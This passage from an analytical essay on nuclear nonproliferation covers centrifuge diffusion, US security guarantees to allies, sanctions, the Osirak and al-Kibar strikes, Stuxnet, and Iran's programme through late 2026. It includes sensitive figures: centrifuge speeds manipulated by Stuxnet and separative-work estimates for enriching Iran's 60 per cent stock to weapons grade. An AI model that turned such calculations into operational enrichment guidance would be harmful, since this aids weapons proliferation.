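The figures support a somewhat narrower claim. Kemp starts with countries that acquired centrifuges, so fourteen out of twenty is not a success rate, and a country that tried for a year and gave up might have gone unnoticed. Libya is on the list even though Kemp says its programme never succeeded. Many of the countries that worked alone were industrial, such as Sweden, Italy and Japan, so the conclusion about developing countries is partly an extrapolation. Kemp also measures only the time to a working design. Kemp thinks mass production is technically easier than the research, but a bomb still requires thousands of centrifuges running together, uranium to feed them and a weapon to put the enriched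 uranium in.

Ten of the twenty countries have never built a nuclear weapon. According to Kemp, this is because most were content to have the option and valued their economic and security ties more than a weapon.

### Why so many projects failed anyway

Weapons projects have become slower, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the technology had become so easy. Hymans's *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012) lists seventeen states whose leaders decided to build a bomb rather than merely explore the idea. All seven projects that began before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that began later, three had succeeded by the time Hymans wrote, after an average of about seventeen years. South Africa took five years, Pakistan eighteen and North Korea twenty-nine (or twenty-six, counting its poor first test in 2006).

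Hymans blames management. In most early projects, even the Soviet one, scientists could make technical decisions without much interference. Most later projects belonged to states under personal rule, where leaders set impossible deadlines, promoted flatterers or played teams off against each other. Money doesn't explain the difference, because the states that failed were on average richer per head than those that succeeded. In *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*, Hymans credits the success of China, an apparent exception, to Nie Rongzhen, a general who protected the scientists from Mao's politics. They finished in 1964, two years before the Cultural Revolution, which sent many people like them to work on farms.

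Iraq is the strongest example for this argument. Its government spent about a billion dollars over nearly a decade and produced only tiny quantities of enriched uranium, none of it highly enriched. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a political scientist who studied the Iraqi and Libyan programmes, explains in War on the Rocks that Saddam Hussein and Muammar Gaddafi had weakened their own state institutions to stay in power. That left both governments without the people and procedures to plan a complicated project or notice when it was going wrong.

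Outside intervention is a rival explanation for part of Hymans's pattern. Of the six projects that had clearly failed, South Korea's ended under American pressure, Iraq's after a war, Syria's apparently after an Israeli air strike, and Libya's in a deal that lifted sanctions. Hymans could answer that better-run projects would have finished before anyone intervened, which seems right for Iraq and Libya.

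Kemp and Hymans disagree less than they appear to, because Kemp measures how long one engineering task takes, while Hymans measures the whole period from the leader's decision to the finished weapon. A small team may well design a centrifuge in two years inside a state that then takes twenty to build a bomb. Kemp accepts that Libya, and possibly Iraq, failed because of their institutions. But bad management is an unreliable safeguard. No treaty created it, and it doesn't stop a competent government that changes its mind about building a bomb, as forecasters in the 1960s feared Sweden and Japan might.

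### Whether imports helped

The other reply to Kemp is that the states of greatest concern did not build their centrifuges alone. *Gas Centrifuges and Nuclear Proliferation*, a conference presentation, says that Pakistan, Iraq, Iran and North Korea could not make the machines themselves and depended on foreign suppliers. Acton notes that three of them run centrifuges based on technology taken from Urenco, the British, Dutch and German enrichment company.

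Kemp answers that most of these countries already had programmes, and that the imports often held them back. The stolen designs that A. Q. Khan brought to Pakistan, and later sold on, were incomplete and described a machine much harder to make than the simple Soviet type. Montgomery, citing Kemp, says the Pakistani design took six years to complete, against an average of about two for simple machines built domestically. Buying abroad also attracted attention. Western intelligence services penetrated Khan's network, and his customers' orders revealed their programmes. Montgomery even calls the spread of centrifuges a net success for nonproliferation.

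That conclusion depends on what the buyers would have done otherwise. If Libya could have built simple centrifuges by itself, Khan slowed it down. If it couldn't, as its later record suggests, then Khan gave it its only chance, and controls on his suppliers were worth having. Kemp also finds that experienced German engineers gave Iraq and South Africa sound advice that probably saved them time.

Controls also matter more for advanced centrifuges than for basic ones. Early Urenco machines delivered 1 separative work unit a year or less, and by 2004 the best were approaching 100, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Tracking the technology*. Enriching enough uranium for one bomb a year therefore takes over five thousand of the early machines but only about fifty or sixty of the later ones. Kemp accepts that controls restrict the spread of advanced models. A state confined to basic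 machines needs a bigger plant and more workers, and has more chances of being caught.

In *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA who largely agrees with Kemp, describes controls as a hurdle that forces states to spend time solving problems for themselves. That delay can be decisive, because a government may fall or a rivalry may cool in the meantime. Romania's effort, for example, did not outlast Ceaușescu. But the delay only helps if somebody makes use of it, and Kemp worries that a state that stops buying equipment abroad may also become harder to detect.

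### Lasers

Lasers could make enrichment plants even smaller. A laser tuned precisely enough affects one uranium isotope but not the other. Development has been slow, and the American programme ended in 1999 after twenty-seven years and more than $2 billion. General Electric then bought the rights to an Australian process called Silex, and its joint venture with Hitachi said that a Silex plant would be smaller than a centrifuge plant and use less energy. Acton points out that the smaller size and lower energy use could also make a secret plant harder to detect.

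In September 2012 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed a commercial Silex plant. The commission had checked how the company would protect classified information, but it considered the wider danger of proliferation a matter for the executive branch, which ignored it. Acton reports that the company wrote its own seven-page assessment of that danger, including three pages of the authors' biographies.

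## Security guarantees to allies

The United States promised to defend several countries on Kemp's list that could enrich uranium but never built a bomb. Specialists call such a promise extended deterrence, because the protector threatens to retaliate for an attack on another country. The promise doesn't make a bomb harder to build, so it restrains an ally only if the ally believes it.

### What the promise has to be worth

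A small addition to Verdier's payoffs shows why belief matters so much. If a rival has the bomb, a state without one loses *z*, while a state that builds its own pays only the cost *c*. Let *p* be the chance, in the ally's own estimate, that its protector would keep the promise. Staying unarmed then costs (1 − *p*)*z* on average, so the ally does at least as well without a bomb if

(1 − *p*)*z* ≤ *c*

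With *z* at 10 and *c* at 4, *p* has to be at least 60 per cent. If the danger, *z*, doubles to 20, *p* has to be at least 80 per cent.

This mechanism is reassurance. The other is coercion, in which the protector threatens to leave if the ally builds a bomb. The ally then loses *c* + *w* by building, where *w* is what the protection would still be worth to it once armed. If *w* is 3, a *p* of 30 per cent is enough to deter it. But *w* depends on *p*, because an ally that already expects its protector to leave has little to lose from the threat. Hearing the threat may also lower the ally's estimate of *p* further.

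Denis Healey, then Britain's defence minister, thought that a 5 per cent chance of American retaliation would deter the Russians, but that reassuring the Europeans took 95 per cent (quoted in Sukin, *How Credible Nuclear Security Guarantees Backfire*). An attacker has to consider even a small chance of losing its cities, while an ally thinks about what happens to it if the American promise fails.

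### Troops, bombs and consultation

No court can make a protector fight, and treaties usually let it decide how to help. In *Atomic Assurance*, Lanoszka (2018) argues that allies therefore pay most attention to the protector's conventional forces on or near their territory. Even a small force can help draw the protector into a war. Before the First World War, the French general Ferdinand Foch said that a single British private would be enough, and that the French would make sure he was killed. Larger forces can also hold off an attack until reinforcements arrive, so the ally's defense doesn't depend entirely on an American president's willingness to start a nuclear war. This became important once the Soviet Union could strike American cities.

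Troops also help with the opposite danger, that a well-protected ally starts a conflict and draws its protector in. Joint planning lets the protector see what the ally is preparing and sometimes restrain it. In South Korea, an American-led command would still control the South Korean military in wartime, although in September 2026 the two presidents discussed handing that control to South Korea, according to Sabah's *Güney Kore ve ABD’den kritik görüşme* (2026).

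*Still a useful myth?* (Desmaele 2025) estimates that the United States also keeps about 100 nuclear bombs in five European NATO countries, where both American and allied aircraft can carry them. In *To help allies, send security guarantees, not nuclear bombs*, Fuhrmann and Sechser (2014) find that such deployments do little to prevent armed conflict compared with the alliance itself. But they measured the effect on attackers. Healey thought reassuring allies was harder than deterring attackers, and bombs on allies' soil might do more to reassure them.

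In the Washington Declaration of April 2023, the United States promised to consult South Korea more closely on nuclear planning and to increase visits by American forces, and South Korea reaffirmed that it would not build nuclear weapons.

### West Germany

In 1954 West Germany promised not to make nuclear weapons on its own territory, but the promise did not cover making them elsewhere. The Eisenhower administration was by then relying more on nuclear weapons and less on soldiers, and American newspapers soon reported plans for large troop withdrawals from Europe. Shortly afterwards West Germany joined France and Italy in a project to develop nuclear weapons together. Charles de Gaulle ended the project when he returned to power in 1958.

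Gerzhoy (2015), in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, uses the West German case to argue that reassurance is not enough. An ally in danger cannot be sure what its protector will do in twenty years, so it will want a bomb as a hedge however good the guarantee looks today. The protector therefore has to threaten to leave if the ally builds one and promise to stay if it doesn't. West Germany had hundreds of thousands of American troops, a formal treaty and American warheads that its own soldiers could physically reach. Its leaders were still interested in a bomb, and Miller (2016) points out in *Article Review 50* that a theory in which reliable protection removes that interest cannot explain this.

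President Kennedy used both threats and assurances. He told the British that the United States would consider "hauling out" of Europe if West Germany broke its 1954 promise, according to the National Security Archive's *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty and the German Nuclear Question*, and in November 1961 he asked Chancellor Konrad Adenauer whether he stood by that promise. The remark to the British is good evidence of Kennedy's thinking, but not of what Adenauer was told. The main assurance was the shared NATO nuclear force, and when the Johnson administration dropped it, West German leaders began to show interest in nuclear weapons again. West Germany signed the NPT in November 1969 and ratified it in 1975.

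Gerzhoy credits American threats and assurances with this outcome. Lanoszka doubts this, finding that Washington tried several alliance remedies without much success and had trouble using its economic power over West Germany. He thinks domestic politics better explains the decisions on the treaty. West Germany signed it a month after Willy Brandt's new government took office, which supports his view. But Gerzhoy's explanation is more useful for the fifteen years before Brandt became chancellor, when West Germany also built no bomb.

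Miller also asks why allies start seeking the bomb if protectors punish those that do. Miller answers that the United States had no reputation for enforcing nonproliferation until the 1970s, so West German leaders may not have expected such pressure.

### South Korea

In 1970 the Nixon administration decided to withdraw one of its two infantry divisions from South Korea and barely consulted the South Korean government. Nixon had also told Asian allies to take the main responsibility for their own defence. In early 1972 President Park Chung-hee secretly ordered trusted officials to obtain the technology for nuclear weapons, according to KEI, a Washington institute that studies Korea. Park evidently judged the American commitment by its troops, since American nuclear weapons were in South Korea the whole time (Jang 2016, *The Evolution of U.S. Extended Deterrence and South Korea’s Nuclear Ambitions*).

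The CIA's station in Seoul reported South Korea's plan to build nuclear weapons in the summer of 1974. The most important purchase in the plan was a French reprocessing plant. The United States threatened South Korea's reactor supplies and promised to keep American troops in the country. In response, South Korea ratified the NPT in 1975 and cancelled the plant early in 1976. Lind and Press (2025) describe the outcome as an exchange in which South Korea, under heavy pressure, gave up its programme for security assurances.

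The assurances did not last long, because President Carter took office in 1977 intending to withdraw all American ground troops from South Korea. That year a South Korean nuclear scientist suggested to the American ambassador that the United States could prevent a weapons programme by giving South Korea the same "nuclear umbrella" as Japan. South Korea already had one. The ambassador thought the proposal showed ignorance, but it also shows that a guarantee can mean little to the people it is supposed to reassure.

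Carter eventually gave up the withdrawal. Hayes and Moon, in *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb*, date Park's effort from 1972 to 1978, so it continued for about two years after the French contract ended. Lanoszka reports breaches of safeguards into the early 1980s. American pressure had stopped one plant fairly quickly, partly because the programme was still primitive and South Korea depended on American nuclear supplies, but ending the country's interest in a bomb took much longer.

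### Taiwan

Taiwan began work towards a bomb after China's 1964 test and continued after ratifying the NPT in 1970. Its fears grew when Nixon sought better relations with China, because the United States had promised to defend Taiwan against China.

The new relationship with China gave Washington another reason to stop the programme. American officials worked quietly, to avoid alarming China and Japan. In 1976 and 1977 they demanded that Taiwan give up reprocessing and threatened the nuclear cooperation that its power stations depended on. Taiwan agreed, but Lanoszka finds that it evaded many of the American efforts. The defence treaty lapsed in 1980, and work on the programme resumed later that decade. In January 1988 Chang Hsien-yi, a senior nuclear scientist who had been informing the CIA, fled to the United States. Washington then made Taiwan shut down its largest research reactor.

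Taiwan does not fit either mechanism well, because the United States could hardly reassure an ally while leaving the alliance, and its threats to leave had lost much of their force. It succeeded instead through control over fuel and technology, together with a very well-placed spy. Lanoszka similarly concludes that once an ally has started a programme, its economic and technological dependence gives the protector its best leverage.

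### Britain and France

Two American allies, Britain and France, still built nuclear weapons. Britain decided to do so in 1947, just after the United States had cut off wartime nuclear cooperation and two years before NATO existed, so the alliance could not have prevented that decision. France is a clearer failure of the American guarantee, because it tested a bomb in 1960 after more than a decade in NATO. Lanoszka argues that both countries feared the United States would abandon them. Of the two, only France can maintain its weapons without American technology.

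British leaders also worried that the Americans might be too ready to fight. Winston Churchill feared that they would "get in a rage" and attack the Soviet Union before it caught up. Some ministers wanted a hydrogen bomb partly so that Washington would have to listen to them. Sukin argues that a highly credible guarantee can therefore increase an ally's interest in its own weapons. In 2021 she gave 1,233 people in Britain a scenario in which Russia attacked a NATO country, and varied how credible the American guarantee was. The more credible guarantee increased both fears of a war driven by the United States and support for investing in British nuclear forces. Britain already has nuclear weapons, though, and supporting more spending on them is a much smaller step than building the first one.

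### What the statistics can show

Bleek and Lorber (2014), in *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation*, combined a statistical analysis of many countries with a study of South Korea from the late 1960s to the mid-1980s. They conclude that guarantees make the states that receive them significantly less likely to seek nuclear weapons. Lanoszka, however, cites one analysis in which states with a nuclear protector were about as likely as others to have a weapons programme, and a test of many rival explanations for proliferation in which alliances were only weakly related to it.

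Many countries under American protection still considered nuclear weapons. By Gerzhoy's count, twelve of twenty-seven American clients explored or pursued them during the Cold War. Lanoszka adds that five of fourteen NATO allies had at least considered them by the 1970s, against one of seven members of the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact. These counts don't show whether guarantees work, because the United States tends to protect countries that are in danger, and those countries are already the most likely to want a bomb. Measuring the effect of guarantees would require knowing what the same countries would have done without protection, which nobody can observe.

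The data can also make guarantees look more effective than they were. Common datasets sort states by whether they have explored, pursued or acquired nuclear weapons, and they often leave out West Germany, Japan and Italy. All three were American allies that sought enrichment or reprocessing while fending off scrutiny. If researchers record them as uninterested, the guarantee appears to have worked perfectly. Sukin objects, more basically, that quantitative studies use formal defence treaties as a proxy for guarantees. An ally can lose faith in a treaty that remains unchanged, as South Korea did in the 1970s.

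Even where an ally held back, the security guarantee may not have been the reason. Lanoszka attributes Norway's restraint mainly to domestic politics. Australia sought nuclear weapons because it doubted an American commitment backed by little military force, and stopped when the Labor Party came to power. Japan ratified the NPT after getting a safeguards agreement it liked. In the review forum introduced by Maddux, the historian Hal Brands asks how much of the restraint in West Germany and South Korea came from the guarantee and how much from the American troops there. Both countries had the guarantee and the troops together, so it's hard to separate their effects. Lanoszka's narrower claim, that alliances are better at preventing interest in a bomb than at ending it, fits the cases well.

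### Allies' doubts in 2025 and 2026

Anderson, Bell and Tretter (2023) argue in *The End of Inhibition?* that American influence over potential proliferators is declining. By one common index, the United States had over 20 per cent of world power in the 1960s, when it was restraining West Germany, and 13 per cent in 2016. It has also lost much of its leverage as a reactor supplier, which it used on South Korea and Taiwan. Of 33 foreign-built power reactors begun since 2000, it supplied four, while Russia and China supplied nineteen. Anderson, Bell and Tretter read the Washington Declaration as a sign that the United States now has to "pay more" for South Korean restraint.

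South Korea now wants more in return for forgoing nuclear weapons. President Yoon Suk-yeol said in January 2023 that the country might build its own if the North Korean threat grew. His successor, Lee Jae-myung, has instead sought nuclear-powered submarines and the right to enrich uranium and reprocess used fuel, and President Trump has backed all three. Fifty years ago, the United States forced South Korea to cancel a reprocessing plant. Civilian enrichment and reprocessing plants would bring South Korea much closer to being able to build nuclear weapons, and naval fuel can be exempt from normal safeguards.

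The South Korean government approved a plan for nuclear-powered submarines on 6 November 2026. Work is to start in 2027, and the first boat is to enter service in the late 2030s. The United States has not yet agreed to supply the fuel. South Korea wants a separate military agreement like Australia's, and a former South Korean vice defence minister expects the new Democratic majorities in Congress to add conditions (Bahk 2026, *Korea's nuclear submarine project faces hurdles despite key approval*). Eliot Kang, a former American nonproliferation official, had warned in June that talk of nuclear arms could complicate the negotiations (Lee 2026, *Long road ahead for Korea-US nuclear sub cooperation, says ex-US official*).

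Polish Prime Minister Donald Tusk said in March 2025 that Poland should pursue the most modern capabilities, including those related to nuclear weapons. Andrzej Duda, Poland's president at the time, asked the United States to station nuclear weapons in the country. That November, Japanese Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi declined to promise that the government would keep all of its non-nuclear principles, one of which bars other countries' nuclear weapons from Japan.

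France has made the most concrete offer. In March 2026 President Emmanuel Macron announced "forward deterrence", which involves allies more closely in French nuclear operations but leaves any decision to use the weapons with the French president. The same week, France and Germany set up a joint nuclear panel, apparently with quiet American approval (Höller, 2026, *France, Germany create panel to advance shared nuclear deterrence plans*). By July, a German air base near Cologne had temporarily hosted a nuclear-capable French jet. RUSI's *Europe Started Talking Nuclear Deterrence. Still Missing* reports that German troops will join a French nuclear exercise this year for the first time, but finds that Europe still lacks a plan for responding together.

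*How France's new nuclear doctrine strengthens NATO* (Marcuz, 2026) explains that Macron means the French offer to complement the American guarantee. According to the Center for Security Studies' *Europe's Changing Nuclear Landscape* (2026), the offer will succeed only if NATO's existing nuclear arrangements continue. That makes it a poor substitute if the Americans leave. It also depends on French voters, who choose a new president in spring 2027, so Gerzhoy's worry about what a protector will do in twenty years applies to France within months.

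In *Foreign Affairs* in November 2025, Moritz Graefrath and Mark Raymond proposed a more radical answer, that the United States should help Germany, Japan and Canada get their own nuclear weapons. An ally with its own bomb would not have to rely on an American promise. Foley, writing in *Jacobin*, replies that other nuclear-armed states would feel free to arm their own friends, and that Graefrath and Raymond do not address how to prevent a wider spread. The United States and the three allies would also have to break or leave the NPT. Washington has a more selfish reason for caution too, because according to Coe and Vaynman, France became a difficult ally once it had the bomb.

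## Sanctions, sabotage and military strikes

A security guarantee rewards an ally for not building nuclear weapons. Governments that start a weapons programme despite a guarantee, or without having been offered one, face penalties ranging from loss of aid to invasion.

The penalties escalate roughly in severity, and each works differently. The threat of sanctions is meant to deter a state from starting a weapons programme. Sanctions already in force make the programme more expensive to continue, and they give the target a reason to bargain because the governments that imposed them can lift them. Sabotage and air strikes destroy equipment, which delays the bomb even if the target still wants it. Invasion removes the government that wanted the bomb. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 partly over a nuclear programme that had already ended after the 1991 Gulf War.

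In Verdier's model, a state gains *z* − *c* − *d* by staying out of the treaty and building a bomb. Sanctions raise *d*, the penalty, while sabotage and bombing raise *c*, the cost of building. But bombing a country may also raise *z*, the intensity of the rivalry. For example, if *z* is 10, *c* is 4 and *d* is 2, the state gains 4 by building. If a strike raises *c* to 7 but also raises *z* to 15, the state gains 6, so it has more reason to build the bomb even though doing so is harder.

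### Why the visible sanctions fail

Nicholas Miller argues in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) that sanctions work best when the threat alone deters a state, so that they never have to be imposed. He argues that sanctions are therefore more effective than they seem from the cases of Pakistan and North Korea, which both built bombs despite them.

Until the mid-1970s the United States punished weapons programmes inconsistently, and a government considering one could reasonably hope to avoid punishment. In 1976 and 1977 Congress passed the Symington and Glenn amendments, which together required the president to cut off economic and military aid to non-nuclear-weapon states that tested a bomb and, under certain conditions, to countries that traded in enrichment or reprocessing technology. Presidents could still grant waivers, and did for Pakistan, but sanctions were now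 the expected response.

Miller argues that leaders consider the risk of sanctions before they start a nuclear weapons program. Those whose countries depend on American trade, aid or protection hold back, so the ones who go ahead have little to lose and sanctions are unlikely to stop them.

Suppose twenty governments each value a bomb at 6. Sixteen depend heavily on the United States and would lose 10 under sanctions, while the other four would lose 2. If the United States imposes sanctions in one case out of four, the dependent states expect to lose 2.5, so all twenty start weapons programs. If it imposes them every time, the dependent states expect to lose 10, so only the other four start programs.

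| | Sanctions in one case out of four | Sanctions in every case |
|---|---|---|
| Programmes started | 20 | 4 |
| Programmes sanctioned | 5 | 4 |
| Sanctioned programmes that stop | 4 (80%) | 0 (0%) |
| Programmes still running | 16 | 4 |

The first policy leaves four times as many programmes running as the second, but anyone who judged the two by how often sanctions made a programme stop would prefer it.

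Because the theory counts visible failures as a sign of hidden success, it needs independent support. Miller supports it by comparing states before and after the laws. In data for 1950 to 2000, states that depended more on the United States were less likely to start a weapons programme, but only after the policy changed. South Korea and Taiwan started theirs while American threats were still hard to predict, then gave way under pressure from Washington, like the dependent states in the first column. The governments behind later programmes, such as those of Iran, North Korea and Syria, had few American ties to lose.

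The comparison still doesn't isolate the effect of sanctions. Many dependent states were also allies, so the protection of an alliance could have kept them from starting weapons programs. The timing makes that explanation less likely, since most of the alliances were decades older than the sanctions laws. It is less useful for ruling out the London guidelines on nuclear exports, which suppliers agreed in the same few years as the laws, or the NPT, which many countries were joining then. Miller's evidence makes it likely that the threat of sanctions deterred some governments, but it is very hard to know how many.

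### Osirak and al-Kibar

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor at Tuwaitha, before it started running. Iraq was a member of the NPT and the reactor was under IAEA safeguards. Prime Minister Menachem Begin's government argued that Iraq meant to use it to make plutonium for bombs. The UN Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack and called it a serious threat to the whole safeguards system.

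Defenders of the raid on Osirak usually argue that it delayed Iraq's pursuit of a bomb. Iraq never obtained plutonium from the reactor, and it had no nuclear weapon when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. Expelling a nuclear-armed Iraq from Kuwait would have been far more dangerous.

In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer used new Iraqi sources and found that, before the raid on the Osirak reactor, Iraq had been drifting towards the option of a bomb but had no committed weapons programme. The reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium for weapons, and French technicians and inspectors would have been watching it. After the raid, Saddam Hussein released the physicist Jafar Dhia Jafar from detention to lead a secret programme. It was much larger than the earlier work and relied on enriching uranium, which didn't need a conspicuous reactor.

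So the raid closed one route to a bomb and gave Iraq a reason to commit to a slower one. Braut-Hegghammer concludes that by 1991 Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability. That seems to overstate the progress of a programme that had produced only tiny amounts of enriched uranium. But after invading Kuwait, Iraq began a crash effort to take highly enriched uranium from its inspected reactor fuel, which might have yielded one bomb. War and intrusive inspections then ended the programme. If Israel's raid delayed Iraq by ten years, the delay mattered because the 1991 war followed, and Israeli planners could not have counted on Iraq invading Kuwait.

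Israel's second strike is better evidence that force can work. In September 2007 its aircraft destroyed a reactor that Syria was secretly building at al-Kibar with North Korean help. President George W. Bush had declined to bomb it. Inspectors hadn't known about the site, and the IAEA only concluded in 2011 that it was very likely a reactor. Its Board then reported Syria to the Security Council, which took no action.

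Syria did not retaliate and, as far as anyone knows, did not rebuild. Israel said nothing publicly about the strike for more than ten years, which let President Bashar al-Assad deny there had been anything to avenge. Syria also depended on foreign help for a plant it couldn't easily replace, while Iraq had scientists who could try another method. Iran is more like Iraq in this respect because it makes its own centrifuges.

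### Stuxnet

Sabotage may provide some of the delay that an air strike would, with less risk of war. Stuxnet, the best-known example, was malicious software that attacked the controls of Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz. Experts widely attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither has admitted responsibility. The plant's control network was not connected to the internet, so the software had to get in on portable drives or through contractors' computers. It did harm only if it found the particular set of Siemens controllers that ran the centrifuges.

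Those centrifuges normally spun at about 1,064 turns a second. Stuxnet raised the speed to 1,410 for fifteen minutes, which put the rotors under dangerous stress. About four weeks later it slowed the machines almost to a standstill for fifty minutes, then returned them to normal speed. An older version closed valves so that gas pressure built up inside the machines, and played recordings of normal readings on the operators' screens. Iranian engineers kept replacing broken centrifuges without knowing why they failed.

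Outsiders discovered the software in 2010. By then Iran had replaced about a thousand of its nearly nine thousand centrifuges, but Natanz went on producing enriched uranium and its output soon rose. In *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013), Jon Lindsay argues that the operation required so much intelligence and testing that only a powerful state could have managed it, and that its effect was modest and temporary. David Sanger reported in the *New York Times* in 2012 that American officials also wanted the operation to persuade Israel not to bomb Iran, and it may have helped do so.

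Sabotage can also provoke its victim, once the victim knows about it. In April 2021 an explosion cut the power at Natanz. Iran blamed Israel and, two days after the explosion, announced that it would enrich uranium to 60 per cent.

### The 2015 agreement and its collapse

Iran hid the plant at Natanz until an opposition group exposed it in 2002. The IAEA's Board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006, and the Council ordered it to stop enriching. When it refused, the Council imposed several rounds of sanctions. Iran still went from a single cascade of 164 centrifuges in 2006 to about 19,000 centrifuges by 2013. But American and European measures against its banks and oil trade more than halved its oil exports, and Iranian leaders wanted relief.

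In July 2015 Iran reached an agreement with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. For fifteen years it would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent and keep no more than 300 kg of enriched uranium, measured as gas. It would also run about 5,000 basic centrifuges for the first ten years, remove the core of a reactor suited to making plutonium, and apply the Additional Protocol. American officials estimated that Iran would then need at least a year to make enough material for one bomb, instead of two or three months. In return Iran got relief from sanctions and kept the right to enrich, which the UN Security Council had tried to deny it.

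The result suggests that sanctions can have some effect even on the hard cases in Miller's theory, provided that many countries join in and the target can get them lifted by making a deal.

President Trump left the agreement in May 2018 and restored American sanctions, although the IAEA had repeatedly found that Iran was keeping to the limits. A year later, Iran began to exceed them. It reached 20 per cent enrichment in January 2021, then stopped applying the Additional Protocol, and reached 60 per cent in April. The IAEA estimated that on 13 June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026).

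Enriching a stock of 440.9 kg of uranium from 60 to 90 per cent would yield about 293 kg, or ten significant quantities, with the waste held at 0.3 per cent. The formula for separative work puts the effort at some 1,300 separative work units (SWU), about a quarter of what it takes to make one significant quantity from natural uranium. The first of the ten would need about 126 SWU. If each centrifuge delivered 5 SWU a year, roughly what outside experts credit to Iran's better models, 175 of them could do that in under eight weeks. Iran would still have to turn the enriched gas into metal and build a weapon around it.

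### The attacks of 2025 and 2026

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance with its obligations, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*. The main issue was Iran's failure to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites. Israel attacked the next day. The United States joined on 22 June, bombing Natanz, Isfahan and the underground plant at Fordow, and a ceasefire followed two days later. American intelligence agencies had told Congress in March that Iran was not building a weapon, though its stock of enriched uranium was larger than any civilian programme could justify.

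In July the Pentagon estimated that the strikes had set Iran's nuclear programme back one to two years. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, about eight months after the ceasefire. Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the world's oil passes. An interim memorandum ended the war in June. The Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026) notes that the war did not destroy the programme and that Iran still has nuclear material.

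The attacks caused inspectors to lose track of that material. Iran suspended cooperation after the first attack, and has since occasionally let inspectors visit undamaged sites, such as the power reactor at Bushehr, but none of the bombed ones. Reuters reported that the IAEA's director general said the June memorandum gave his inspectors access, while Iran's deputy foreign minister said no access was planned. The figure of 440.9 kg is therefore for the day the first attack began, and the IAEA cannot establish how much material there is now or where it is.

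On 9 September 2026 the IAEA Board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council, the first such referral of Iran in twenty years. Russia, China and Niger voted against. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), the Council is unlikely to act, because Russia and China can veto any resolution and have said the referral lacks a legal basis. The older UN sanctions, which the 2015 agreement had suspended, came back into force in 2025. But Kossaify's *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council* (2026) reported that the committee responsible for them could not function.

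In June 2025 Iran told IAEA inspectors about an enrichment plant in the Isfahan complex. They were due to visit it on the day Israel attacked, and have never seen it. In a report of 13 November, the IAEA said it had observed regular traffic at the entrance to the nearby tunnels where it believes Iran keeps its highly enriched uranium. The Arms Control Association presumes the agency fears that Iran is moving some of the stock towards the plant. If the plant survived the bombing and has even a few hundred working centrifuges, it would be large enough for the calculation above.

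Neither side has hurried to settle. President Trump wrote on 12 November that the United States doesn't need a deal, and he moved Vice President JD Vance, who had worked on the memorandum, to domestic issues. Mohsen Rezaei, the head of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, said that no enriched material would leave the country, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran Will Not Allow Enriched Nuclear Material to Leave the Country* (2026). On 29 November Iran's nuclear chief ruled out inspections of threatened or attacked sites until the IAEA condemned the strikes, according to *Iran’s nuclear chief* (2026) from Press TV, the Iranian state broadcaster. On 6 December Iran's mission in Vienna rejected a 3 per cent ceiling on enrichment, saying that neither the NPT nor any other binding instrument sets one, according to Press TV's *Iran mission rejects arbitrary caps on ‘inalienable’ right to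 enrichment* (2026). The mission is right on that legal point, since the 3.67 per cent limit came from the 2015 agreement.

### Whether force upheld the regime

Defenders of military force can say that Iraq and Syria never got a bomb and that Iran still doesn't have one. The nonproliferation regime has no enforcement body of its own, and the UN Security Council took no action on Syria in 2011 and will probably take none on Iran. A government that defies inspectors may therefore have nothing to fear except the states willing to attack it. Keeping Iran from getting a bomb might also keep Saudi Arabia from getting one, since its crown prince has promised to match an Iranian bomb.

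The case against force is that it convinces governments that complying with the treaty won't protect them. Rezaei argued in August that people everywhere had seen that membership of the treaty "does nothing to prevent a U.S. attack", in remarks translated in AGSI's *Is Iran Planning to Withdraw From the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty?*. Rezaei has an obvious interest in this claim, but the logic is sound. A threat deters cheating only if a government expects to be treated better when it complies. Suppose a government puts the chance of an attack at 30 per cent if it cheats and 5 per cent if it doesn't. Complying then lowers its risk by 25 points. If attacks become more common and the government comes to believe that the risk is 25 per cent even when it complies, complying lowers its risk by only 5 points.

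When Iran was attacked, the Board had just found it in breach and it had made a large stock of uranium with little civilian use, so it is not a clean example of a compliant member under attack. Osirak is a harder case for defenders of force, because the reactor was under inspection and the Board had made no finding against Iraq. The best evidence for Iran's complaint is that the United States reimposed sanctions even though Iran had kept, from 2016 to 2018, to an agreement that went well beyond its treaty obligations. If sanctions deter when governments can predict them, as Miller reasons, then it is just as important that governments can expect to be left alone if they comply.

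Using force also reduces what inspectors can learn about a nuclear program. Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, Reza Najafi, said that blaming Iran for the loss of monitoring reverses cause and effect, according to Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026). Najafi has also called safe access to the bombed sites materially impossible. That is a reasonable objection to inspecting the tunnels and wrecked buildings, but Iran has also refused to send the IAEA an updated report on its nuclear material, which the agency could read without entering the sites.

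On the evidence so far, strikes delay a programme by a year or two if the country can rebuild by itself, and possibly permanently if it can't. They also make it harder to know what the country does next. The value of the delay depends on how governments use it, and since June 2025 they have used it mainly to fight another war.

### Iran's debate on leaving the treaty

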